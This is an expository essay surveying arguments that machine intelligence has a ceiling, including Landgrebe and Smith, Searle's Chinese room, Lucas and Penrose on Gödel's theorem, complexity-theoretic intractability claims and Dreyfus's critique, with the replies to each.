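# Is there a ceiling on machine intelligence? Arguments from principle and the evidence from robotics and AI

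## What does it mean to say that machine intelligence has a ceiling?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do what people and animals do with their minds, such as perceiving, planning, using language and solving problems. Robotics gives such a computer a body. Some philosophers, mathematicians and engineers argue that machines cannot pass a certain level of intelligence, no matter what method their builders use or how much time and money they spend. An argument for this conclusion is called a glass-ceiling argument.

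Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, and Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, wrote a book arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people across the whole range of mental tasks, is impossible. Smith places AGI "beyond the boundary of what is even in principle achievable" by a machine in the university's press release for the book, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022). The second edition, Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), keeps the thesis. Their reason, very roughly, is that mathematics cannot adequately model a system as complex as a human being.

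Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, describe the claim as "modal and universal". It is modal because it concerns what can happen rather than what will, and universal because it covers every machine that anyone could ever build. They accept that the failures of present AI systems therefore do not prove them right, since a later system could still succeed. Their allies sometimes miss this.

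### Three kinds of limit

The word "cannot" can refer to different kinds of limit. A limit in principle comes from logic, mathematics or physical law, so no engineering can remove it. The standard example is the perpetual motion machine, which conservation of energy rules out however well it is built. The University at Buffalo release compares AGI to such a machine.

A limit on one method of building machines might not apply to another. According to *The Chinese Room Argument* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from 1965 that formal rules for manipulating symbols could not capture key features of human mental life. Even if he was entirely right, his conclusion covers only programs made of such rules, which were the main kind at the time. Much of the field has since moved to machine learning, in which a network adjusts itself to examples and nobody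 writes out the rules. Machine learning has its own limits, but Müller judges in his survey *Philosophy of AI* that they are less restrictive than people had thought for many years.

Practical limits come from cost, data, energy or time. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* called the computers that controlled robots at the time "much too feeble" to match the brain's specialised machinery for perception, but said it was only a matter of time before they could.

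Debates go wrong when someone argues for one of these ceilings and concludes another. For example, an article in Mind Matters (2025), an outlet sceptical of machine minds, discusses how complex a robot dog would have to be. It reasonably suggests that there may be an upper limit to the complexity that engineers can build and maintain economically. It then says that everything in the universe eventually reaches a ceiling, and that mechanical intelligence may be the ceiling for robotics. But an economic limit moves whenever parts get cheaper, and we can't infer from it what a machine could do if someone paid to build it.

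Landgrebe and Smith's book is the more serious case. In his review, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at Smith's university, objects that the book shows AGI to be impossible only in practice, and only with current mathematical techniques. He notes that the book says complex systems fail to meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", which leaves room for types not yet discovered. To establish a limit in principle, Landgrebe and Smith would also have to show that no other type is possible, and Rapaport finds no argument for this in the book.

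Smith's own remarks in 2022 seem to support him. Smith said that overcoming the barrier would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of the calculus. He meant this to sound hopeless, but an obstacle that new mathematics would remove is a limit of the mathematics we have, which is a weaker claim than the perpetual motion comparison suggests. The 2026 restatement does not settle the matter. In it, Landgrebe and Smith say that their argument does not concern computing speed or hardware, which sets it apart from the ordinary practical limits. They also say that simulating a brain may be possible in principle, but they assert the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models one would need. It is hard to see how that phrase supports "no machine will ever" unless "in practice" means in any possible practice, and in that case the argument still needs the missing premise.

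People make the same mistake in the other direction. Someone shows that no law of nature forbids an intelligent machine, and the audience concludes that one is on its way. But the absence of a limit in principle doesn't remove any limits of method or practical limits, so people might never find out how to build such a machine even if it is possible.

### How high the ceiling hangs

Arguments for a ceiling also differ in where they place it. The 2022 press release puts it at three different levels on a single page. It presents the book as an argument against machines that surpass human intelligence, then says that AI matching the general intelligence of humans is impossible. Near the end, it reports the authors' view that nobody can engineer a machine to rival the cognitive performance of a crow.

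These claims differ greatly in strength. If machines cannot reach the level of a crow, they cannot reach ours, and if they cannot reach ours, they cannot go far beyond it. Rapaport's reconstruction of the book includes the upper part of this argument, that without AGI there can be no AGI with more than human powers, and therefore no "Singularity", the point at which machines pass human intelligence. But refuting the claim of a lower ceiling leaves the higher ones open. A robot as clever as a crow would refute the claim about crows but not the claim that machines cannot reach human level. A human-level machine, one that does the full range of human tasks, including physical ones, as well as people do, would still leave open whether there is a ceiling a little above us.

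To say that intelligence has a ceiling assumes that it can be placed on a scale, and it isn't obvious that it can. Müller offers an informal scale based on how animals deal with a window pane. A fly keeps bumping into it. A cobra sees an obstacle and tries to get round it, and a cat might remember the pane from last time. A chimpanzee may realise that a stone will break the glass, and a human being may look for the key. This scale fits a definition he takes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. But Robohub's *why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* denies that intelligence is a single thing that animals have more or less of. People have analytical, emotional and social intelligence, among others, and need all of them. If that is right, a machine could far exceed us in one ability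 and fall below the crow in another, so anyone who asserts a ceiling has to say which ability it applies to.

"Human level" is an imprecise term. Rapaport credits his colleague Stuart Shapiro with the observation that human intelligence covers a range. A machine only has to fall somewhere within that range, and need not copy any particular person perfectly.

### What robots add

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed to count a machine as intelligent if a judge, exchanging written messages with it and with a person, could not tell which was which. Robohub's *from disembodied bytes to robots that think and act like humans* explains that Turing left bodies out of the test to remove cues he considered irrelevant. A machine could therefore pass without being able to do physical tasks such as finding a light switch or picking up a cup. The same article describes a 2008 contest of this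 type in which a program called Elbot fooled three of twelve judges, one short of the third that Turing's standard required.

A robot has to perceive through cameras and touch sensors, keep its balance, judge how hard to grip, and cope when a cup is somewhere unexpected. How much of this it must do depends on how far people have arranged its surroundings for it. Müller notes that people have always made their own tasks easier by changing the environment, with roads, signs and maps, and that they now do the same for AI systems. Engineers lay out an assembly line around a welding arm, but nobody has arranged a stranger's kitchen for a robot. Smith's version of the ceiling depends on this contrast. He grants that machine learning can outperform people in confined settings where rules determine everything, but denies that it can discover the rules of an activity in an "open environment", which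 he says the human brain does every day.

People disagree about whether any of this counts as intelligence. When the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, discussed a robot challenge on its blog, a reader named Tim Tyler replied that building robot controllers is a different problem from intelligence, and a rather difficult one because each attempt takes so long to build and test. He thought games and puzzles were purer tests. The follow-up post, Foresight Institute's *Is Robo Habilis a gateway to Intelligence?*, describes his view as fairly widely held. The Robohub article on 2029 argues instead that human intelligence is embodied and that treating mind and body as separable parts is a mistake.

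The choice between these views affects how we interpret a robot's failures. If a robot cannot fold a shirt, Tyler would blame its motors and sensors, while on the other view the robot may lack some intelligence. Tyler's point that robots are slow to test holds on either view, and it describes a practical limit. A programmer can rerun a chess program in a moment, but a robot that falls downstairs must be repaired before the next test.

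### Performance and understanding

Whether a machine can do something is a separate question from whether it understands what it is doing or feels anything while doing it. The best-known argument about understanding and feeling in machines is the Chinese room, which the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. It is not a reason to expect a ceiling on machine intelligence, although people often cite it as one.

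*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to claims about Roger Schank's programs at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't state whether he ate the hamburger, but Schank's program had a stock of information about restaurants and could answer that question as a person would. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

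Searle, who knows no Chinese, asks us to imagine him alone in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rulebook tells him which characters to hand back when others come in, based only on their shapes. Without his knowing it, the people outside regard what they send in as stories and questions, and what he returns as answers. He becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from those of native speakers, but he still does not understand any Chinese. A computer running the same program does only what he does, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

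Many people have tried to answer this. According to the systems reply, the man does not understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper does. Searle responds that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese. The robot reply is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle then imagines himself inside the robot, doing the computer's job. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera and some of those he sends out move the limbs, but he doesn't know that, and for him the work is still shuffling shapes.

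Searle starts by supposing that a machine performs flawlessly, because he wants to show that it could still lack understanding. In the article he attacks what he calls strong AI, the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. He does not object there to weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. If he is right, a robot that cooked, repaired engines and argued about philosophy as well as anyone could still understand none of it. But supposing such performance does not show that it is possible, so the argument does not support optimism about what machines can do either.

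Searle sees "no reason in principle" why a machine could not understand English or Chinese, because in an important sense our bodies and brains are such machines. He objects to the idea that a program alone is enough for understanding, so the limit he describes is, in the terms used above, a limit of a method. The question of what a machine can feel raises similar problems. Searle later restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 argument does not directly support that step.

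Landgrebe and Smith's claim about the crow is about what machines can do, so a machine's performance could disprove it, but no performance could disprove Searle's claim.

### Armchair arguments and the opposite conjecture

Searle's argument is what philosophers call an armchair argument, because he reached his conclusion by reasoning alone, without building a room or testing a program. Law (2025) explains the term as shorthand for things one can do in the head, such as mathematics, logic and sudoku. By contrast, you can't work out in your head whether it is raining; you have to look, or ask somebody who has.

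The word "armchair" need not be an insult. *Philosophy or Auto-Anthropology?* (2019) likens philosophy at its best to theoretical physics, which people also do in armchairs, and adds that one must first know a lot about the phenomena. A claim about every possible machine seems to call for reasoning, since nobody can test them all. Many authors take as their model Gödel's theorem, a mathematical proof that certain formal systems must leave some truths unproved.

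Most glass-ceiling arguments are less pure than that, however, because even when their logic is strict, they depend on a premise that has to be checked empirically. Searle explicitly assumes, as "an empirical fact", that processes in the brain produce understanding. He treats whether some other chemistry could also produce it as a question for investigation, like whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll. Landgrebe and Smith's argument requires human beings to be complex systems of a particular sort, which mathematics alone cannot establish.

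Optimists also began with a claim about what is possible in principle, rather than with evidence. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which helped give the field its name, starts from the conjecture that people could in principle describe learning, and everything else that makes up intelligence, so exactly "that a machine can be made to simulate it". This is the opposite of Smith's claim and equally sweeping. Searle could accept it, because a claim about simulating intelligence concerns only performance.

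McCarthy and colleagues proposed a two-month study by ten people. They called their claim a conjecture and gave no argument for it in the proposal. Seventy years of incomplete success have not refuted it, since the right description may still be missing, and they have not proved Smith's claim either. McCarthy and colleagues thought that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small, but that the major obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them.

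## Do theorems of logic and computation limit what machines can do?

By the time McCarthy and his colleagues wrote their conjecture in 1955, mathematicians had proved that no computer program can do certain tasks. Kurt Gödel published his incompleteness theorems in 1931, and in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can compute certain precisely defined functions. These are limits in principle, but each theorem applies to a particular class of systems and a particular task, and none is about intelligence. Deriving a ceiling on machine intelligence from them requires a further premise, and the disputes are nearly always about that premise.

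### Gödel's theorem and Lucas's argument

A formal system is a list of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them, precise enough for a machine to check every step. It is consistent if it never yields both a statement and its negation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, the first theorem is that any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic has statements in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove.

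Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that a statement about numbers could also serve as a statement about proofs. This let him write a formula G that amounts to "there is no proof of this formula in F". If F contained a proof of G, F could also prove by plain arithmetic that this proof exists. F would then prove the negation of G as well and would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore contains no proof of G, which is what G states, so G is true. A refinement of the construction ensures that F does not disprove G either. One can add G to F as a new axiom, but the enlarged system has an unprovable formula of its own, and so on without end.

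The Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this to argue that minds are not machines. His argument has four steps:

1. Every machine is a concrete instance of a formal system. Its construction and program fix the axioms and rules, and the statements it puts out as true are its theorems.
2. So for any machine that is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula that the machine cannot put out as true.
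3. We can see that this formula is true.
4. So no machine is a complete or adequate model of the mind.

Lucas's argument requires only that, for any machine somebody builds, there is a formula on which a person does better than that machine. The formula can differ from one machine to the next. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that, if Lucas is right, nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans, even in principle.

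This would be an odd ceiling, though, because a machine could surpass us at medicine, engineering and most of mathematics and still be unable to prove its own Gödel formula. Lucas also did not think his argument ruled out artificial minds. He allowed that people might one day create a mind out of silicon, as they already create minds by having children. He would not have counted it as a machine in his sense, because it would no longer behave as a fixed formal system.

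Most critics attack the third step. The reasoning that shows G to be true assumes that F is consistent, so a person who does not know whether F is consistent knows only that if F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove that conditional too. Gödel used this fact to reach his second theorem, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If it could, it could use the conditional to prove G, which it cannot do. The person can therefore outdo the machine only by knowing that the machine is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared in print.

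Most mathematicians are confident that a small, familiar system such as ordinary arithmetic is consistent. Lucas needs the same confidence about a system that captures everything a human mathematician can do, which might have billions of rules that nobody has ever read. Mathematicians have been wrong about the consistency of much smaller systems. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, built one on a handful of axioms that seemed obvious to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction.

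Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, so a machine that guesses, errs and revises can output its Gödel formula as true along with its other guesses. Turing made a related point in a 1947 lecture, when he said that if we expect a machine to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent. Lucas anticipated this kind of objection and argued that people could not be inconsistent machines. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent formal system proves every statement, whereas people treat their contradictions as mistakes to correct and do not assert everything. But a machine need not use standard logic. Paraconsistent logics prevent a contradiction from spreading to everything else, and a programmer can also write a program that withdraws a claim when it runs into a contradiction.

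Another old reply applies the argument to Lucas himself, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If he asserts it, he contradicts himself, so he cannot consistently assert it, and the sentence is true, as everyone else can say. Some of his defenders answer that Lucas can still recognise that the sentence is true, even though he can't assert it. That may be right, but then failing to assert a particular truth is a weak sign of inferior intelligence, and the machine's failure is of much the same kind.

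Some logicians also object to the first step. A computer manipulates symbols, and which formula a string of symbols expresses depends on the code we use to read it. A machine has no Gödel formula until someone chooses a code, and a machine that never outputs its Gödel formula under one code may well do so under another.

### What Turing and Gödel concluded

Turing discussed what he called the mathematical objection in 1950, in the paper that proposed his written test. He accepted that any particular machine has limits of this kind, but said people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has none. He added that we often give wrong answers ourselves, so we have no right to be very pleased when a machine gives one. He also argued that each time we beat a machine this way, we beat only that machine and not all machines at once, and another might be cleverer.

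Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his theorems than Lucas did. The philosopher Peter Koellner stresses that Gödel thought they bore on whether the mind could be mechanised but did not argue that they ruled it out. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded that either the human mind, even within pure mathematics, infinitely surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that no human mind can ever solve. He was inclined to believe the first, because he trusted that human reason could eventually settle every question it could pose, but he knew that his theorems did not prove this. Someone who accepts that some problems may be forever beyond us can accept the theorems and still think that a machine could equal us.

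Both halves of Gödel's conclusion concern an idealised mind. Koellner defines mechanism, for this purpose, as the thesis that the mathematical outputs of an idealised human mind can coincide with those of an idealised finite machine. An actual mathematician proves a finite number of theorems in a lifetime, and a simple program could print the same list. So Gödel's theorems cannot show that a machine would fall short of what any actual person has done or will do. They could only show a difference between a machine and an imaginary mathematician who has unlimited time and memory and corrects every mistake.

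### Penrose's version and his answer to critics

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His version relies on soundness, which is stronger than consistency. A sound procedure yields only true statements. Suppose that mathematicians establish truths by following a procedure that a computer could follow, and that they know which procedure it is and that it is sound. Since it is sound, it is consistent, so its Gödel formula is true. Mathematicians can go through this reasoning and so establish the formula, but the procedure cannot yield it. This contradicts the assumption that they were using that procedure.

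It follows that mathematicians do not use a procedure they can know to be sound. They may still use one that is slightly unsound, one that is sound although they cannot know that it is, or one they cannot identify. Penrose rejects possibilities of this sort as implausible, and only then concludes that mathematical understanding is not computation. Yet they seem rather likely for a product of evolution, and we do not know the rules by which we recognise faces either.

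Critics objected that human mathematical reasoning may be unsound. Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, pointed out that people can believe false things to be true, so human mathematical understanding need not be consistent. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that his argument concerns only the truths that remain beyond doubt after correction. He calls these truths unassailable and takes them to be the output of a sound system. This moves the argument from working mathematicians to an ideal community of them. But a machine that corrects its errors would also have an ideal version. Penrose also assumes that the human ideal is sound, which would have to be established, since Frege's axioms seemed unassailable too until they were found to be inconsistent.

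In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, the logician Feferman (1995) partly agreed with Penrose about how mathematicians work. He held that they proceed by trial and error, insight and inspiration rather than by searching mechanically through possible proofs. But he rejected Penrose's argument. Trial and error in particular is no obstacle for a machine, since programs already work that way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a wide consensus that arguments of this type fail, although critics disagree about where. In the more recent *Gödel and the nature of the mind*, Wrigley, a logician at the London School of Economics, agrees that the incompleteness theorems do not show that the mind is non-computational. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), an essay against AGI, still cites Lucas and Penrose for the claim that human mathematical insight goes beyond algorithms.

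If Penrose is right, no Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer with unlimited time and memory, can do what mathematicians do. Penrose looks for the missing ingredient in physics. He believes that when a quantum system settles into one of its possible states, a process takes place that no algorithm could reproduce. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that on this view thinking may still be computational in some sense, though a Turing machine could not match it. An engineer who understood the physics could then try to build a device that used it. Even Penrose's full conclusion would therefore limit only digital computers, which are one way of building a thinking machine, unless he can also show that only a living brain can use the process.

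### The halting problem

Turing's 1936 theorem is easier to prove than Gödel's. It implies that no single program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will finish or run forever.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose there is a perfect checker, H. We can use it to write a program, D, that takes the text of a program as its input. D first runs H to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text. If the answer is yes, D loops forever. If the answer is no, D halts. We then give D its own text. If H outputs that D halts, D loops forever, and if H outputs that D loops, D halts. H is wrong either way, so there cannot be a perfect checker. This holds for every Turing machine, however much time and memory it has.

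The theorem rules out a single method that correctly determines whether each program halts, but it does not identify any one program for which no machine can determine this. Many cases are easy, and a practical checker can settle many of them if it is allowed to answer "don't know" for the rest.

People, like machines, cannot work out for every program whether it will halt. A beginner could write a ten-line program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and that has been an open question since 1742, so nobody knows whether the program halts. The halting problem would put a ceiling on machines below the human level only if people could answer every question of this form, and the only reason to believe they can is a prior belief that people exceed machines.

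Lucas chose Gödel's theorem over Turing's because Gödel's raises the question of truth. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect on his paper, Lucas (2003) acknowledges that Turing's theorem is fairly easy to prove and applies directly to Turing machines, whereas Gödel's is horribly difficult and applies to machines less obviously. But Gödel's theorem supplies a formula that is true as well as unprovable, and a human observer seems able to see that it is true. This is why Lucas's argument depends so heavily on what the observer really knows.

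### The learning problem of van Rooij and colleagues

Gödel's and Turing's theorems set no time limit, so a program that delivers its answer after a trillion years still counts as having succeeded. Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n². When n is 100, n² is ten thousand steps. If the number of steps instead doubles each time n grows by one, an input of size 100 takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and a computer that does a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years.

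In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that building a human-like or human-level mind is intractable in this sense. Unlike Lucas, they accept that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a suitable program exists, but they deny that anyone can find it in a realistic time. They give little weight to possibility in principle, and quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

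They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to produce a human-like program from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. She draws her examples from a distribution D, which fixes how likely each pair is. Her data contain no errors, she can draw as many examples as she has time for, and she may use any learning method, present or future. The program must fit into a memory of size K.

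The standard that she has to meet is very low. Write B for the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ for those that a person might show in situation s. Somebody who picked behaviours at random would pick a human one with probability |Bₛ|/|B|. If there are 1,024 possible behaviours and 16 of them are human, that is 1 in 64. Dr. Ingenia must find a program A for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n),

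where n is the length of the description of the situation. The margin ε(n) may be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. She does not even have to succeed every time, since a similarly small chance of success, δ(n), is enough. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and their "Ingenia Theorem" is that it is intractable.

They prove it by linking it to a quite artificial second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of examples, each consisting of a string of n bits and an answer of 0 or 1. One of two things is guaranteed to be true: either an efficient program no longer than k predicts the answer perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to decide which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, even though the two possibilities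 are so far apart that telling them apart sounds easy.

Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could feed it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours, and test the program it returns on fresh examples. We would repeat this a manageable number of times and keep the best program. If a perfect program exists, the method will very probably have found one that beats chance. If none exists, nothing it returns can beat chance by a noticeable margin. We could therefore quickly tell which case we were in, which contradicts what Hirahara proved, so no such learning method exists.

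Calling the problem "intractable" here relies on unproven assumptions. The term means that the problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly (P ≠ NP), even by a program that makes random choices (NP ⊄ BPP). Nobody has proved either claim, and Guerzhoy names both as assumptions behind arguments of this type.

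Guerzhoy goes further and suggests that assuming P ≠ NP here may beg the question. The Earth is a physical system, and its physical processes produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This argument seems too quick, because intractability concerns how the work grows as problems get larger, while evolution solved one problem of one size, using a whole planet and billions of years. Evolution also never had to imitate an existing creature from samples of its behaviour, which is Dr. Ingenia's task.

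### Guerzhoy's objection

A more serious difficulty is unrelated to P and NP. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets D be any distribution from which a program can quickly draw examples. The examples from Perfect-vs-Chance need not have anything to do with people, so a method that learns human behaviour well might fail on them completely. A fast method for learning human behaviour therefore would not give us a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, and the proof does not reach its contradiction.

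Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People who play chess nearly always make legal moves, and the scenes they look at have a structure that random pixels lack. A program can quickly generate examples in which the "behaviour" is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the result. No learner can find a pattern in such examples, but nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour contains anything similar.

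To show the fault, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. The mathematics of the proof stays the same, so it would show that learning to label these pictures is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it in 2012. Because one could reply that the network was extraordinarily lucky, he adds an easier example. Telling whether a picture's average brightness is below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, is certainly tractable, but the proof would rule that out too.

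The proof does establish a worst-case result, that any fast learning method fails on some distribution that is easy to sample from. Computer scientists have known something like this since the 1980s. Guerzhoy compares applying this result to human behaviour to saying that a particular logic puzzle must be hard because puzzles of that general type are hard, when some of them have a special structure that makes them easy.

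Van Rooij and colleagues present their idealisations as a reason to trust the result. Dr. Ingenia has perfect data and a very low target, so a real engineer's task should be harder still. This argument depends on every change simplifying the problem, but asking for a method that copes with every distribution makes it harder, and they have not shown that real human data are at least as hard as the worst case. Guerzhoy reports that the paper and its first author emphasise the requirement that a program be able to sample from D quickly. He answers that this restriction lets in far too much, including the hash function.

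A defender could argue that human behaviour includes the hard cases. People with pencil and paper can carry out more or less any algorithm, so the record of what they do may include the outputs of arbitrarily difficult programs. Guerzhoy doubts that people execute arbitrary algorithms. Learning might also be much easier if the data included people's intermediate steps, and without those steps the task could become unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key. It is hard to see why failing at that would count as a lack of intelligence, since a person who watched someone else encrypt messages would also fail.

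The authors conclude that existing AI systems do not meet even the theorem's low standard, and that people who find a system human-like have not tested it critically enough. But a language model that predicts the next word of a human text does far better than someone picking words at random from a dictionary. This makes it hard to believe that human behaviour is one of the distributions on which all fast learners do no better than chance. It does not strictly refute the theorem, which is about how performance changes as situations get longer and more complex, because no finite set of tests can settle that.

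Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI is inevitable, a more modest point that does not depend on their theorem. To establish a ceiling, they would need a mathematical description of the distribution of human behaviour and a proof that this distribution is hard to learn. Cognitive science cannot currently provide the first. Even with both, the ceiling would apply only to building a mind from samples of behaviour, not to other routes such as copying the structure of a brain.

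### No free lunch, and a ceiling just above us

The no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning are related results that people sometimes cite against general intelligence. Suppose a learner has seen nine balls, all red, and has to guess whether the tenth is red or blue. If we count every arrangement that fits the first nine balls, half have a red tenth ball and half have a blue one, so "red" is on average no better a guess than "blue". The theorems extend this to whole classes of learning problems, showing that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over every possible problem.

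This implies a ceiling on machines only if we also assume that the world is equally likely to be any of these possibilities. In that case, brains could not learn anything either. Successful learners have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others, and they do well where that bias suits the world. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had one that suited photographs. Guerzhoy accepts that we might never find a bias suitable for training an AGI, but says that, as far as he knows, no one has proved that finding one is mathematically impossible. Whether learning works depends on what our universe is like, so anyone who denies that it can work for machines needs evidence about the universe.

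Complexity theory is also used to argue for a higher ceiling, just above human level. Many useful problems, such as finding the best possible plan, get harder so steeply that even a vastly faster machine could solve only slightly larger ones. Proponents conclude that machines would face the same limit as humans and could never do much better in the real world. The essayist Gwern thinks this very unlikely. Machines can draw on additional resources, and one algorithm can be many times faster than another even if the work grows at the same rate. A small advantage in intelligence can also bring a large advantage in results. A chess player who sees slightly further than her opponent wins most of the games, even if both are far from perfect play. The limit may be real, but the argument gives no reason to think that humans are already close to it, and complexity theory provides none because it does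 not describe how capable humans are.

### A bound on transformers

Some theorems concern a single kind of machine, and these imply limits much more directly. An n-gram model is an old type of language model that predicts the next word from a fixed number of preceding words. Guerzhoy points out that no such model can add two whole numbers of arbitrary length, because the numbers can always be longer than the text it takes into account. This is a limit in principle on n-gram models, but other kinds of machine can add long numbers.

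Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue for a bound on what transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, can compute. A transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The arithmetic it does for each token depends on the network's design and the length N of the text so far, growing roughly as N², but not on how hard the question is. Complexity theorists have proved that some problems need more steps than that, whatever the algorithm. A transformer that must answer in a single pass will therefore get some cases of those problems wrong, however it was trained.

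The bound covers one pass through the network. A person can't multiply 48,317 by 9,026 at a glance either, but can do it with pencil and paper. Similarly, a language model can write out intermediate steps before it answers. Each token of working gives it another pass, and it can read back what it has written, so the total arithmetic grows with the length of the working. Van Rooij and colleagues also cite proofs that certain highly idealised networks that feed their results back into themselves can compute anything a Turing machine can. If the model can call on external tools, it can write an ordinary program for the multiplication and have a computer run it, so the bound on the network no longer limits the answer.

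A model can still take only a finite number of steps before it runs out of memory or its user runs out of money, and it may make a mistake at any of them. To re-establish a ceiling, one would have to show that no feasible number of steps is enough for the tasks people do, or that mistakes accumulate faster than the model can find and correct them. The theorem about a single pass implies neither, and researchers have to measure how often a model makes mistakes over a long piece of work.

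## Is human intelligence too complex or too embodied to be built?

Lucas and van Rooij based their arguments for a ceiling on theorems about formal systems and programs. Other critics start from what people are like. Every intelligent thing we know of is a living creature with a body and a past, in a world that never quite repeats itself. Dreyfus argued that intelligence depends on having such a body and past. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the creature and its world are too complex for anyone to model.

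### Dreyfus on rules and bodies

Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT in the early 1960s, when AI researchers there were promising machines that could think. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired him to assess the field and published his report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in 1965. He expanded its argument in a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

The programs Dreyfus criticised stored facts as symbols and applied explicit rules to them. He thought people mostly don't work this way. Someone making tea in a strange kitchen doesn't consult a list of facts about kitchens. She wants tea and knows how to handle a kettle, so she notices the kettle and ignores the wallpaper. Dreyfus argued that rules can't supply this sense of what matters, because each rule works only in the right situation. The program then needs another rule for recognising that situation, and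 a further rule for applying that one.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave a small example of the problem. A boy looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box would not fit inside a writing pen. A programmer can add a rule about the sizes of boxes and pens, but the next sentence will depend on some other fact, and there is no obvious end to the facts that might matter.

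In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world* (2024), the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland sums up Dreyfus's conclusion that computers cannot acquire human-like intelligence because they have no body, no childhood and no cultural practice.

### Mac Hack and Papert's reply

Dreyfus reported in 1965 that chess programs played badly and that a ten-year-old had beaten one. He also wrote that strong players see at a glance which part of the board deserves attention, whereas a program has to count through the possible moves. In 1967 he played Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and lost.

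AI researchers enjoyed Dreyfus's defeat. He protested that he had only described the programs of 1965 and had never said that computers could not play chess. That seems fair, and one defeat of an amateur proves little. Deep Blue's 1997 win over the world champion, Garry Kasparov, is more awkward for him. IBM's machine won by examining around 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus may have been right that people don't play like that, but the machine didn't need to play like a person to win.

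Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, answered Dreyfus in a 1968 memo subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*. He ridiculed Dreyfus's claim that nobody could reasonably expect a computer-controlled arm to move fast enough for ping-pong. The claim was a guess about a practical limit, and Russell Andersson of Bell Labs proved it wrong in the 1980s by building a robot that played ping-pong against people.

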